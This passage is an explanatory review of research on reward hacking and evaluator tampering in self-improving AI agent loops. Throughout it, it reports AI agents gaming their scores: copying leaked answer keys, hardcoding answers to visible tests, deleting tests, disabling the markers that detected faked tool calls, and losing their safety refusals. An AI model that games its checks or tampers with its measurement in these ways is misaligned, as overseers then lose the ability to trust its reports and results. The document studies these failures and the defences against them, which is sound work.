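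A loophole is a flaw that has no effect until the search finds it. For example, a judge that gives marks for certain keywords may agree with people about every ordinary answer, because nobody wrote those answers with the keywords in mind. A developer who compares the judge with people before the search begins has a good chance of catching a bias towards long replies, but could miss the keyword flaw completely.

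### Why the true value rises and then falls

Measuring the damage with human raters would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" model whose scores stood in for what people really want. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller models on most of those labels to predict which answer it would score higher. They then picked answers by a small model's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

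When they generated $n$ answers and kept the one the small model liked best, the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selection has moved from the answers the model would normally give. The number $\alpha$ sets how fast the true value climbs at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it bends back down. The true value peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

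With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best of 6 answers has a true value of 0.74, the best of 148 reaches the peak of 1.00, and the best of 22,000 falls to 0.75. The small model's score rises throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it with 60,000.

Answer length illustrates the cause. Longer answers may usually be better in the training pairs, so the small model learns to score them higher. At first, selecting by its score favors fuller answers, which are a real improvement. Later it favors padded answers unlike any in the training pairs, and the model keeps scoring them higher. Gao and colleagues think most of the fall in quality comes from moving beyond the kinds of answers in the training pairs, since ordinary noise can't cause a fall.

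Larger evaluators and more training data made the fall gentler. An evaluator trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. A larger model writing the answers reached its peak at almost the same distance as a smaller one, so it did not exploit the evaluator any faster. The experiments used GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curve might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate an evaluator. The formula is now mainly of historical interest, though the curve's general shape still holds.

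Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of evaluator training data to the picture. In their model, the best gain anyone can achieve grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the evaluator and $K$ is $d^2$. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further selection gains nothing and risks chasing the evaluator's errors. Their experiments fit the predicted dependence on $M$ very well, though for the smallest evaluator a curve in plain $\log M$ fits almost equally well. Either way, data buys room slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent. A loop can run ten times as many rounds next week at little trouble to anyone, but its owner probably can't collect hundreds of times as many human ratings.

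### Wahi's field report

In these experiments the gold model could always supply the right answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of loops in production use, where nobody had a gold model. The loops rewrote prompts and tested them on ten sets of cases, nine for reviewing contracts and compliance documents and one for rating code quality. Wahi lists eleven ways the scores went wrong.

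In an early prototype, the loop tried to improve a judge, an agent that rated code from 1 to 5, by bringing its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. The average error started at 0.96. One proposed change replaced the entire grading instructions with a placeholder. Without instructions, the judge wrote unstructured prose, the surrounding program found no ratings in it, and an error-handling rule silently filled in a 3 for everything. The average error fell to 0.92, and the loop promoted the emptied prompt as the best so far.

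Suppose people rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge that has read them rates them 4, 4, 2 and 5. The judge's average error is 1.25, while rating every program 3 gives an average error of 0.5. Average error rewards guessing the middle, whereas a measure of whether better code gets higher ratings would give no credit for rating every program 3.

A wrong label did more damage. The labels for the compliance cases came from human reviewers, but the program that imported them recorded a clause as acceptable whenever it didn't find a particular phrase, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the score but removed a skill the agent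 had started with.

In that case, someone had given the loop the error it followed, but in another the loop found an error on its own. A judge compared the agent's explanations with a reviewer's and gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, so the optimiser made the agent open every explanation with a fixed passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent got no better at finding violations.

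The highest scores came from copying. In early runs, agents had access to files left over from previous tests, some of which contained the expected answers. On a set of 47 contract cases, the agent scored 100 percent with file access and 68.1 percent without it. On five other sets, scores also fell from 100 percent to between 35.3 and 88.9 percent without file access.

Copying may not explain all of the difference, because the clean runs also took away tools the agents were used to. In one such run, four cases timed out after the prompt told the agent to read a reference file it could no longer open. But the answer key for one of the 47 cases wrongly listed an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, and the copying agents gave that answer even though no honest reading of the contract leads to it.

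Several of the other failures are biases of the judge. It gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness because the code was tidy and conventionally named, but an expert gave it 1 because it leaked memory until it crashed. In a contract review, the agent flagged an unlawful three-year term with automatic renewal, and the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon instead.

### Six rounds of calibrating a judge

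The obvious remedy is to improve the judge. Wahi tried over six rounds to match the code-quality judge's scores to reference ratings for 54 code directories.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to curb generosity | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for one kind of memory leak | 25 | 0.69 |
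| 4 | Extra steps for checking its reasoning | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for a second kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of improving the judge's instructions achieved nothing. The sixth round changed only the order of the output. A language model writes its output in order, so if the score comes first, the reasons that follow tend to defend it. Wahi concludes that a judge can ignore or dilute advice but can't get around a fixed output order.

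The principle is sensible, and it resembles Shah and Kathrotia's finding that an agent ignored a written rule but could not bypass the same rule in code. But the table supports it only weakly, because each round is a single run and the last one beats the original by three directories. The drop in average error is stronger evidence, but human experts rated only 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to agree with those experts rated the other 39, so for most of the test the judge was learning to match another model's ratings, as Wahi acknowledges.

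A judge tuned on a few examples can also perform much worse on a larger set. The judge reached 80 percent exact agreement on the 15 directories used for tuning, but only 51.9 percent on all 54 with the same prompt.

### Separate powers and checks that overrule the judge

Wahi keeps the LLM judge but no longer treats its verdict as final. The system, PROCTOR, divides the work among four agents. A critic reads the failed cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not propose any wording. An optimiser drafts a small change, but can't run tests or apply changes. A "teacher" reviews the draft. Only the fourth agent, the orchestrator, can use tools, run the tests and install a change. The first three have no access to files and start each round with no memory of earlier ones, so they can't look for saved answers.

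A change $p$ to the prompt $S$ has to pass three gates:

$$M(p) = 1, \qquad T(p) = 1, \qquad R(S + p) \geq R(S)$$

$M$ stands for the mechanical checks, $T$ is the teacher's verdict and $R$ is the pass rate on the training cases. The checks come first, and if one fails, the teacher's verdict doesn't matter. They limit the number of edits and new examples, search the new text for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still works and still specifies the agreed output format. The last check would probably have stopped the emptied grading prompt.

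The third gate keeps changes that don't affect the score. A rule like this let useless guards accumulate in the *Phantom Guardrails* experiment, so PROCTOR's prompts may well collect harmless clutter too.

The orchestrator also sets aside about a fifth of the cases at the start, and the other agents never see them. It reads only the overall pass rate on these cases, and treats a rise in the training score without a rise in the held-out score as a warning. In the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim that the gains really generalise, but 10.5 points is two cases out of 19. Seven of the ten sets have fewer than 20 cases, and for those PROCTOR skips the held-out test.

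Held-out cases expose memorised answers and lucky scores, but if the same judge marks them, its faults affect the held-out scores too. The passage of standard terms would have raised the judge's scores on new contracts as much as on old ones.

Wahi got the idea for a clever safeguard from the faulty answer key. Wahi now plants a case that no agent can pass without seeing the answers, so a score of 100 percent sets off an investigation. A support desk could include a test conversation in which the expected refund is $37.41 and nothing in the text explains that amount. An agent that pays exactly $37.41 has seen the answers. The developer doesn't need to know how it got them, which is a big advantage over searching for known tricks. However, the method only catches agents that copy answers, and an agent could escape it by getting the planted case wrong on purpose, though Wahi has not seen one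 do so.

These precautions take very little compute. In the one run with complete usage records, the three advisory agents used about 15,000 tokens, while testing the result used about 45 million.

### Thirteen rejections

Over about 50 iterations, Wahi counts 13 changes that the automatic checks rejected or reversed.

| Reason | Number | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the change | 6 | The teacher had approved all six |
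| New text told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 | Forbidden by the mechanical check |
| Too many new examples | 2 | The optimiser's own instructions allowed three, the check allowed one |
| Grading instructions replaced by a placeholder | 1 | The early prototype described above |
| Agent passed an unpassable case | 1 | Copied answers |

The individual entries are less impressive than their total suggests. Six are ordinary retesting, which any loop with an acceptance rule does. Two happened because somebody wrote the instructions and the check separately, and the two conflicted. The emptied prompt is an odd inclusion because, by Wahi's own account, the loop promoted it and only a human audit caught it. The three instructions to read files or run commands are the clearest successes. No check fired on the largest set of cases.

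The six retests show that the teacher can approve harmful changes, since one it approved cut a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. The teacher reads a proposed change without seeing its effects, and the optimiser has up to three attempts to satisfy the teacher, with its earlier objections in memory. A draft that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be more acceptable to the teacher. Wahi admits that the defence therefore repeats the problem it is meant to solve.

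Wahi also lists three of the eleven failures as having no mechanical remedy, including the judge that gives more weight to a semicolon than to a three-year term and a judge that rejects a correct explanation because it differs from the reviewer's. To keep judges from scoring tidy code too generously, Wahi proposes fixed score caps and a set of judges that argue opposite sides, but has not tested the full design. Wahi used models from only one family and did not compare the loop with one that lacked these safeguards. The report is good evidence that such failures happen in practice, but it doesn't show how often they happen or how much of the protection comes from each safeguard.

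### Visible tests and hidden tests

The best source on how often this happens is *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an experiment by Weco AI, the company behind AIDE². The researchers gave agents 43 kernels to speed up and 10 programming-contest problems to optimise. Each agent saw only a score based on the kernel's speed in isolation or the result on a few of the contest's test cases. After up to 100 steps, the researchers put the kernels into real training programs and ran the contest solutions on the full set of cases. In 73.8 percent of the kernel optimisations and 46.8 percent of the algorithm optimisations, the score the agent saw had improved but the real result had not.

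In the basic set-up, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of the three models on kernels, at 84.0 percent, and the lowest on algorithms, at 33.3 percent. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on kernels, at 70.5 percent, and the highest on algorithms, at 55.7 percent. The type of task therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

These figures include honest improvements that produced no measurable gain as well as exploits, so they do not mean that agents cheated three times out of four. If a kernel accounts for 1 percent of a training program's running time, an honest improvement to it will barely change the total, and measurement noise could easily hide the gain.

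On the kernels, the gap between the share of visible successes and the share of real ones grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. This growth is more worrying than the size of the gap. The agents probably find the easy, legitimate improvements first. After that, a shortcut may be the easiest way to raise the score, and because each new solution builds on the best-scoring one, a shortcut found at step 12 can still be there at step 100.

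Asking the agents to review their own work for signs of exploitation gave erratic results. On kernels, the exploitation rate fell from 78.5 to 61.5 percent when they reviewed their work after a random 15 percent of steps, but it did not improve at 10 or 20 percent. Reviewing after every new best score reduced the rate to 59.1 percent on kernels but raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on algorithms.

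In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint that study and extend the idea to whole programs. Their 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Agents can see tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests combine the same features as a user would. They measure reward hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

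The agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests almost everywhere, so those tests barely distinguished good programs from bad ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. Gaps were bigger for larger programs, growing at the 90th percentile by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, with a lot of scatter. Extra rounds of search did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

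In the worst case, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, instead produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests. The table passed 97 percent of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it because the table scored higher.

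Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits like this. More often, an agent built each feature separately and never made them work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, with no sign of deliberate cheating. This is reward hacking only in a loose sense, but it still misleads anyone who relies on the visible score.

Adding feature combinations to the visible tests cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task, apparently because the agent could not satisfy so many demands at once. Human supervision does not remove the problem either. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler under continuous supervision, using a respected suite of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures were on invalid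 programs that it should have rejected, which the suite had never checked.

### Why AIDE² went the other way

More search made things worse in the kernel study, yet the rate of reward hacking on kernels fell from one generation of AIDE² agents to the next. These results may not conflict, because the loops selected different things. The kernel study selected solutions using a score the agent could see, while AIDE² selected agents using scores hidden from them. It is quite possible that any one AIDE² agent exploits the visible score more the longer it runs, and that later agents do so less than earlier ones.

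The final agent's prompts include a reminder about hidden data, which might explain much of the fall even without selection. The two studies also used different models and different definitions of reward hacking, so AIDE²'s starting figure of 55 percent is not comparable with the 73.8 percent here.

Rerunning the AIDE² loop with visible scores in the acceptance rule would directly test whether hidden scores caused the rate to fall, but Srikanth and colleagues report no such run. If hidden scores were the cause, a support desk could copy the method only in part. It can hide some conversations from the tuner, but AIDE²'s hidden scores came from running code on unseen data. If the desk's usual LLM judge grades the hidden conversations, a phrase that the judge overrates will raise the hidden score too.

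## When an agent alters the way it is measured

Hidden test cases protect a loop only while the agents can't change how the system runs, scores and records them. At the invented support desk, raising the refund limit lifted the weekly average from 4.10 to 4.22. Suppose the tuner instead stops sending rating forms to the 80 customers whose large claims have to wait for an employee. The other 920 rate the desk as before, and the average becomes

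$$\frac{800 \times 4.2 + 120 \times 4.5}{920} = 4.24$$

That beats the higher refund limit and costs nothing, although no customer gets better service.

Raising the limit exploits a fixed evaluator, because the grader still surveys everyone and the tuner has found something the grader overvalues. Dropping the forms is tampering, because the 4.24 average comes from a different group of customers than the 4.10 average. The tuner could also tamper with the evaluator by counting every 3 as a 4, with the selection rule by keeping changes that lower the average, or with the records by rewriting last week's 4.10 as 3.90 so that this week looks better.

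### Locking the evaluator

Tampering is the easier of the two to block. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks in a workspace that contained the evaluation script. They counted tampering as successful only if the script had changed and its score disagreed with a trusted reference. The agents tried to alter the evaluation in half of the runs, though nobody had told them to cheat. When the researchers scored the work with a clean copy outside the workspace, no attempt succeeded, but the runs took about 25 to 31 percent longer.

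The study is better evidence that the lock works than of how often agents tamper. It tested two small models that are now old. Both tampered exactly half the time, and each ran in two agent designs, so one design may have edited the script nearly every time and the other hardly ever.

A lock does not stop an agent from exploiting a weak criterion. *BenchShield* (2026), which describes a monitoring tool for agent benchmarks, notes that a run can do this while respecting every declared boundary. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a more general limit: no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their proof builds a program that, without altering the gate, runs it on itself, then works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The proof covers programs with no limit on their running time. Moser and colleagues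 also show that a gate can be exactly right about a narrower score, such as what each of a finite list of candidates does within a fixed time.

### When an agent has a reason to tamper

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out formally when tampering pays. They study agents that act to maximise their total reward. A reward function, usually a program on a nearby computer, turns the state of the world into a number:

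$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function's settings at that time. The designers want the agent to earn reward by improving $S_t$, but if its actions can also affect $\Theta$, it may be able to earn reward by changing the settings instead. In the paper's terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so raises the reward it observes. The agent can have an instrumental goal to change the settings only if a chain of causes runs from its actions through $\Theta$ to its reward.

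In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks. The user corrects its settings if the agent walks past, but the agent can also flip them itself by stepping on two special squares. An ordinary agent's best plan is to make both objects count as +1 and collect everything.

The remedy is to judge every plan by the reward function the agent has now. At time $k$, the agent maximises

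$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

where $m$ is the last step. Changing the settings later no longer adds anything to the total, so the direct reason to tamper disappears.

If the agent foresees that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it still has an indirect reason to protect the present one. In the example, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or step on the squares, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. But it also won't protect its reward function from accidents.

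None of this stops an agent from tampering with the reward function's inputs. Suppose a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived. The reward function is intact, and its current settings give the full reward for the false arrival. One proposed solution is to reward the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what its sensors report, but then the reward function has to interpret those beliefs.

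### Where the theory fits language-model agents badly

The remedy assumes an agent that compares plans by calculating their future rewards, but a language model in a harness usually has no explicit reward function. In a self-evaluation loop, much of the selection happens outside the model, in the acceptance rule. The loop can therefore keep a change that disables the evaluator, even if no agent planned it, as long as it tries the change and records a higher score.

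The conditions in the proofs also look doubtful here. The reward function has to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. In many loops, other agents can read the files that hold the tests and scores, so a tuner that edits the grading criteria may also change how the responder behaves. Rewards also have to depend on the state of the world and not on later settings of the reward function, but a tuner prompted to get the average rating to 4.5 is aiming for a number that next week's grader will produce. Nobody has a dependable way to read beliefs out of a language model and score them.

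The basic idea still works if the developer moves it into the acceptance rule. Write $g_\theta$ for the evaluator that belongs to version $\theta$. If every version brings its own evaluator, the loop accepts a change when

$$g_{\theta'}(\theta') > g_{\theta_t}(\theta_t)$$

The safer rule scores both versions with the present evaluator:

$$g_{\theta_t}(\theta') > g_{\theta_t}(\theta_t)$$

Suppose the support desk has 50 test conversations and the present responder passes 46, or 92 percent. A new version passes 44 and deletes five of the six tests it fails. It scores 44 out of 45, or 97.8 percent, on the shortened list, so the loose rule accepts it. It scores 88 percent on the original 50 tests, so the safer rule rejects it. The safer rule still fails if the new version gives false information to an evaluator it has left intact, as does the remedy the rule is based on.

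### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known case of an agent altering the way it is measured comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The system is based on the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite helped. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced them with tests. A coding agent studies the logs of its own attempts, picks an improvement and edits its own code. The system tests the resulting agent on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. Any agent in the archive can become the parent of the next one, but high scorers and agents with few offspring are more likely to be chosen. The agents can't edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

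After 80 rounds, the share of real software problems solved on the benchmark SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 percent. Progress levelled off early in a control run where the original agent made all the edits.

The incident happened in a separate experiment. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of calling the tool. In one log it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any. The researchers asked the system to fix this. To detect imitated calls, they had the harness write special markers into the log at every real tool call. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn one point per task for avoiding this. If it earned that point, it could earn another for using tools in every model call. The final score was the average over three tasks.

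In 150 rounds, the best honest agent, number 96, scored 1.67. The changes in its lineage included removing invented tool results from the output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers into the log, although agents were instructed not to change them. The model then had no markers to copy, so the detector found none. A loop that installed the highest scorer would have chosen agent 114, which still had the fault.

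This is what Everitt and colleagues call input tampering. The detector was intact, so scoring agent 114 with the old detector would still have given 2.0. The researchers had hidden the checking code while the agents edited themselves. This did not prevent the hacking, but they report that such hacking was more frequent when the code was not hidden.

It's hard to say whether the model was cheating. It may have worked out how the detector functioned, or it may have lost track of an instruction. A comment in the new code describes the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which is a routine kind of tidying in programming. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, calls the change hacking and says the archive's record of every change made it easy to catch, though someone still had to check that record.

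### Five roles and seven obligations

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines how common such edits are. It labels each edit by the part of the loop it affects and the obligation it breaks. The five parts, or functional roles, are execution (running a version), evaluation (scoring it), selection (choosing what to keep), recording (writing down results) and propagation (passing records and memory to later rounds). The table gives an invented support-desk example of a breach for each of the seven obligations.

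| Obligation | A breach at the support desk |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The grader counts fast replies as satisfied customers |
| Representational fidelity | The tuner saves a 4.10 as 4.50 |
| Procedural integrity | The tuner keeps a change without the week's trial |
| Authorisation and access | The tuner reads the held-out conversations |
| Protected artefacts | The tuner edits the answer key |
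| Provenance | Ratings for the old prompt appear under the new one |
| Completeness | Eighty unhappy customers get no rating form |

Real changes come without verified labels, so Wang and colleagues made a test set. They took recorded changes from three self-improving systems and had the model GPT 5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits. Both edits in a pair have the same location and apparent purpose, but only one breaks an obligation. The test set has about 1,800 samples for each of two tasks: judging a marked edit and finding the bad edits unaided. Claude Opus 5 judged marked edits most accurately, getting 90.4 percent right. For the audit, they used the much cheaper GPT 5.6 Luna. Unaided, it found 74.9 percent of the inserted tampering and flagged 6.3 percent of the inserted benign edits.

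They then ran Luna on the published records of five systems: AFlow, the Darwin Gödel Machine, ADAS, HyperAgents and ScientistOne. In ADAS, described in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), one agent programs a series of new agents. HyperAgents, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also edit the procedure that generates improvements. ScientistOne is an automated research system that edits its workspace but not its own harness.

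| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

### How many of the findings are real

The 6.3 percent false-alarm rate is per benign edit, and one iteration can contain many edits. If Luna flags each of $n$ harmless edits independently, the chance of at least one false finding is

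$$1 - (1 - 0.063)^n$$

The chance of at least one false alarm is 18 percent for 3 edits, 48 percent for 10 and 73 percent for 20. False alarms alone could produce rates like those of AFlow and HyperAgents. They probably don't, because the planted benign edits were designed to resemble tampering, and ordinary edits should be easier to tell from tampering. Luna also misses a quarter of the planted tampering, which lowers the rates. But the 6.3 percent false alarm rate leaves out false alarms elsewhere in a change, and the test set contains no changes from ADAS, the system with the highest rate. The researchers also inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand. The most useful check would be to run Luna on whole iterations that people had confirmed to be free of tampering.

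The rates also can't mean that agents rewrote the official score in most iterations. In ADAS, the programming agent writes only a function that takes a task and returns an answer, and the system scores that function afterwards. In HyperAgents, the agents aren't allowed to edit the evaluator or the task data, yet Luna assigned 59 percent of its findings there to the evaluation role. Many of these findings probably concern the agents' own checks and score-keeping. Two of the HyperAgents tasks, reviewing papers and grading mathematics, also consist of making judgements, so Luna could have labelled ordinary changes to that work as evaluation. When Luna had to find planted tampering itself, it named the correct role for only about 40 percent of the edits, with missed edits counted as wrong.

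The labels also ignore intent and whether the change helped the agent. This is reasonable, because a code change doesn't reveal intent, and a false record misleads the next version whether it came from a trick or a bug. But "tampering rate" is a misleading name for a figure that includes honest mistakes. The figure is closer to an estimate of how often an iteration makes the system's results or records less trustworthy.

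The evidence on persistence has a similar weakness. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, flagged edits from the first ten iterations were often still present in the final best agent, 80 to 100 iterations later. This is believable, since nothing in those loops checked for such edits. But harmless edits persist too, and so would any that were flagged by mistake. To show that selection favours tampering, the audit would have to compare the two kinds of edit and find that tampered ones last longer than ordinary ones.

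### Is dropping a broken test tampering?

Suppose the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, but one of the 50 test conversations still requires a refund on day 20. The responder correctly refuses the refund and fails the test. The tuner then deletes the test, which raises the pass rate from 92 percent (46 of 50) to 93.9 percent (46 of 49).

Someone has to make repairs like this, as the maintainers of Terminal-Bench did. If changing tests were banned, the loop would keep training its responder to break the shop's policy.

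The two definitions give different results in this case. By Atinafu and Cohen's criteria, the deletion is tampering because the evaluator has changed and its score differs from that of the trusted copy, even though the trusted copy is wrong. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, the result depends on the conditions the user was relying on. The deletion is maintenance if the managers have allowed the tuner to retire outdated tests, but it is unauthorised if they have reserved that decision for themselves, even if the tuner was right to delete the test.

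The same edit can be acceptable in one system and tampering in another, depending on whether the agent has permission to make it. The HyperAgents researchers normally keep the rule for choosing parents fixed, but in one trial they let the agents rewrite it. The agents replaced random choice with more sensible methods. Their average score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule, though the differences were not statistically significant. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) goes further and lets the loop replace its evaluators, as long as each new one passes a check against known answers.

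At the support desk, the deletion does harm mainly if the loop counts the rise from 92 to 93.9 percent as progress. The old responder should be rescored on the same 49 tests, which also gives it 46 out of 49 and removes the apparent gain. Rescoring isn't enough if the tuner chooses which tests to retire, because it could pick the ones that only its new version fails. The managers can look for this bias by checking whether the tuner also retires outdated tests that the responder passes, since unbiased maintenance would remove those too, even though it lowers the score.

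## What the loop leaves unmeasured, and whether safety must decay

Suppose nobody at the invented support desk tampers with anything. Every customer gets a rating form, the grader averages the ratings correctly, and the managers want higher ratings. The responder's prompt also tells it to verify a customer's identity before discussing an order, but no score depends on whether it does so.

Every accepted change rewrites the prompt. If each rewrite has a 3 percent chance of losing that sentence by accident, the chance that it has gone after 20 of them is

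$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46$$

Nothing brings the sentence back, because a prompt that includes it scores no better. If customers find identity checks annoying, prompts without the sentence will score slightly higher and the loop will lose it sooner. If they find the checks reassuring, the loop will keep the sentence without any instruction to do so. What happens to an unmeasured property therefore depends on how it affects the score.

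Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, describe the same gap in agents that learn by saving successful strategies:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{(q_t, s_t) : r_{\text{task}} > \delta\}$$

The agent adds the query $q_t$ and strategy $s_t$ to its memory $M$ if the task reward exceeds a threshold $\delta$. The rule has no threshold for safety, privacy or fairness.

Ordinary skills can fade for the same reason. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), agents that had learned algebra got worse at it after moving on to other subjects. Safety is probably one of many things a loop can lose while it improves at something else.

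### Misevolution in weights, memory, tools and workflows

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. The researchers looked for it in each main part of an agent that a loop can change.

The tests of weight changes used models trained with Absolute-Zero, in which one model writes coding problems and solves them while a Python interpreter checks the answers. This score is about as reliable as a score can be, and the training problems contained nothing openly harmful. Yet all the models gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests after training. In a 200-step run with a test every ten steps, safety declined gradually. SEAgent, which operates a computer and sets its own exercises, also became less safe. It stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. According to *A Cross-Scenario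 Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), its rate of completing unsafe tasks rose from 39.5 to 55.3 percent.

These results don't show that self-training is worse than other training. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning unintentionally weakened a model's safety. The Absolute-Zero models also started from base models, which haven't had the training that usually teaches a model to refuse, so they had less safety to lose.

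The memory results are more striking because the model itself never changed. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of real software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then added these strategies to its prompt and gave it 160 different requests for malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. With the strategies added, about a quarter of the requests ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack, so the fall in refusals somewhat overstates the new danger.

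In another memory test, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case had a history of past actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. In more than 60 percent of the cases, leading models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had been rewarded in the past, against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply, because reassurance had received good feedback before. Without the histories, no model gave an unsafe answer.

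Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the 60 percent measures how often agents follow a misleading record, not how often a loop produces one. In a smaller experiment, the record built up over 100 rounds of simulated customer service. The agent behaved safely until about round 60, then abruptly got worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it apparently concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This was one run with ten test questions, but the agent's behavior was very close to what the invented support desk did with its refund limit.

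To test tool-making, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. For example, an agent might first write a tool that unpacks an archive, then use it on an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5 percent of the second tasks went wrong, either because the tool had a security flaw or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then later used it on medical records, leaving in the ages and postal codes that can identify a patient. Agents also rarely noticed malicious code in software they were about to adopt, and the best model refused only 7.3 percent of 371 infected samples. Unlike the memory results, these figures don't compare agents before and after they evolved, so they may mostly reflect ordinary carelessness about security, although saving a tool can carry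 a careless mistake into later tasks.

For workflows, the researchers ran AFlow's search for 20 rounds on programming problems. It found a workflow that writes three answers and picks one. Refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and successful attacks rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent. Simple arithmetic could explain most of the lost refusals. If the three attempts were independent and the workflow always preferred an answer to a refusal, it would refuse only when all three attempts did:

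$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

That is 4.8 percent, close to the measured 5.6. Attempts by one model are not really independent, so the match may be partly luck. The researchers also saw the selection step choose the more detailed answer, which tends to be more harmful when the code is malicious. The workflow would have looked to a reviewer like a sensible way to get better code.

### Remedies and later studies

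The simplest remedies were short prompt instructions for the memory agents to treat old experiences as references and decide for themselves, and for the workflow's selection step to take safety into account.

| What the loop had changed | Measure | Before | After | With the added words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a coding agent | Refuses to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory in the 40 written cases | Acts against the user or business | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
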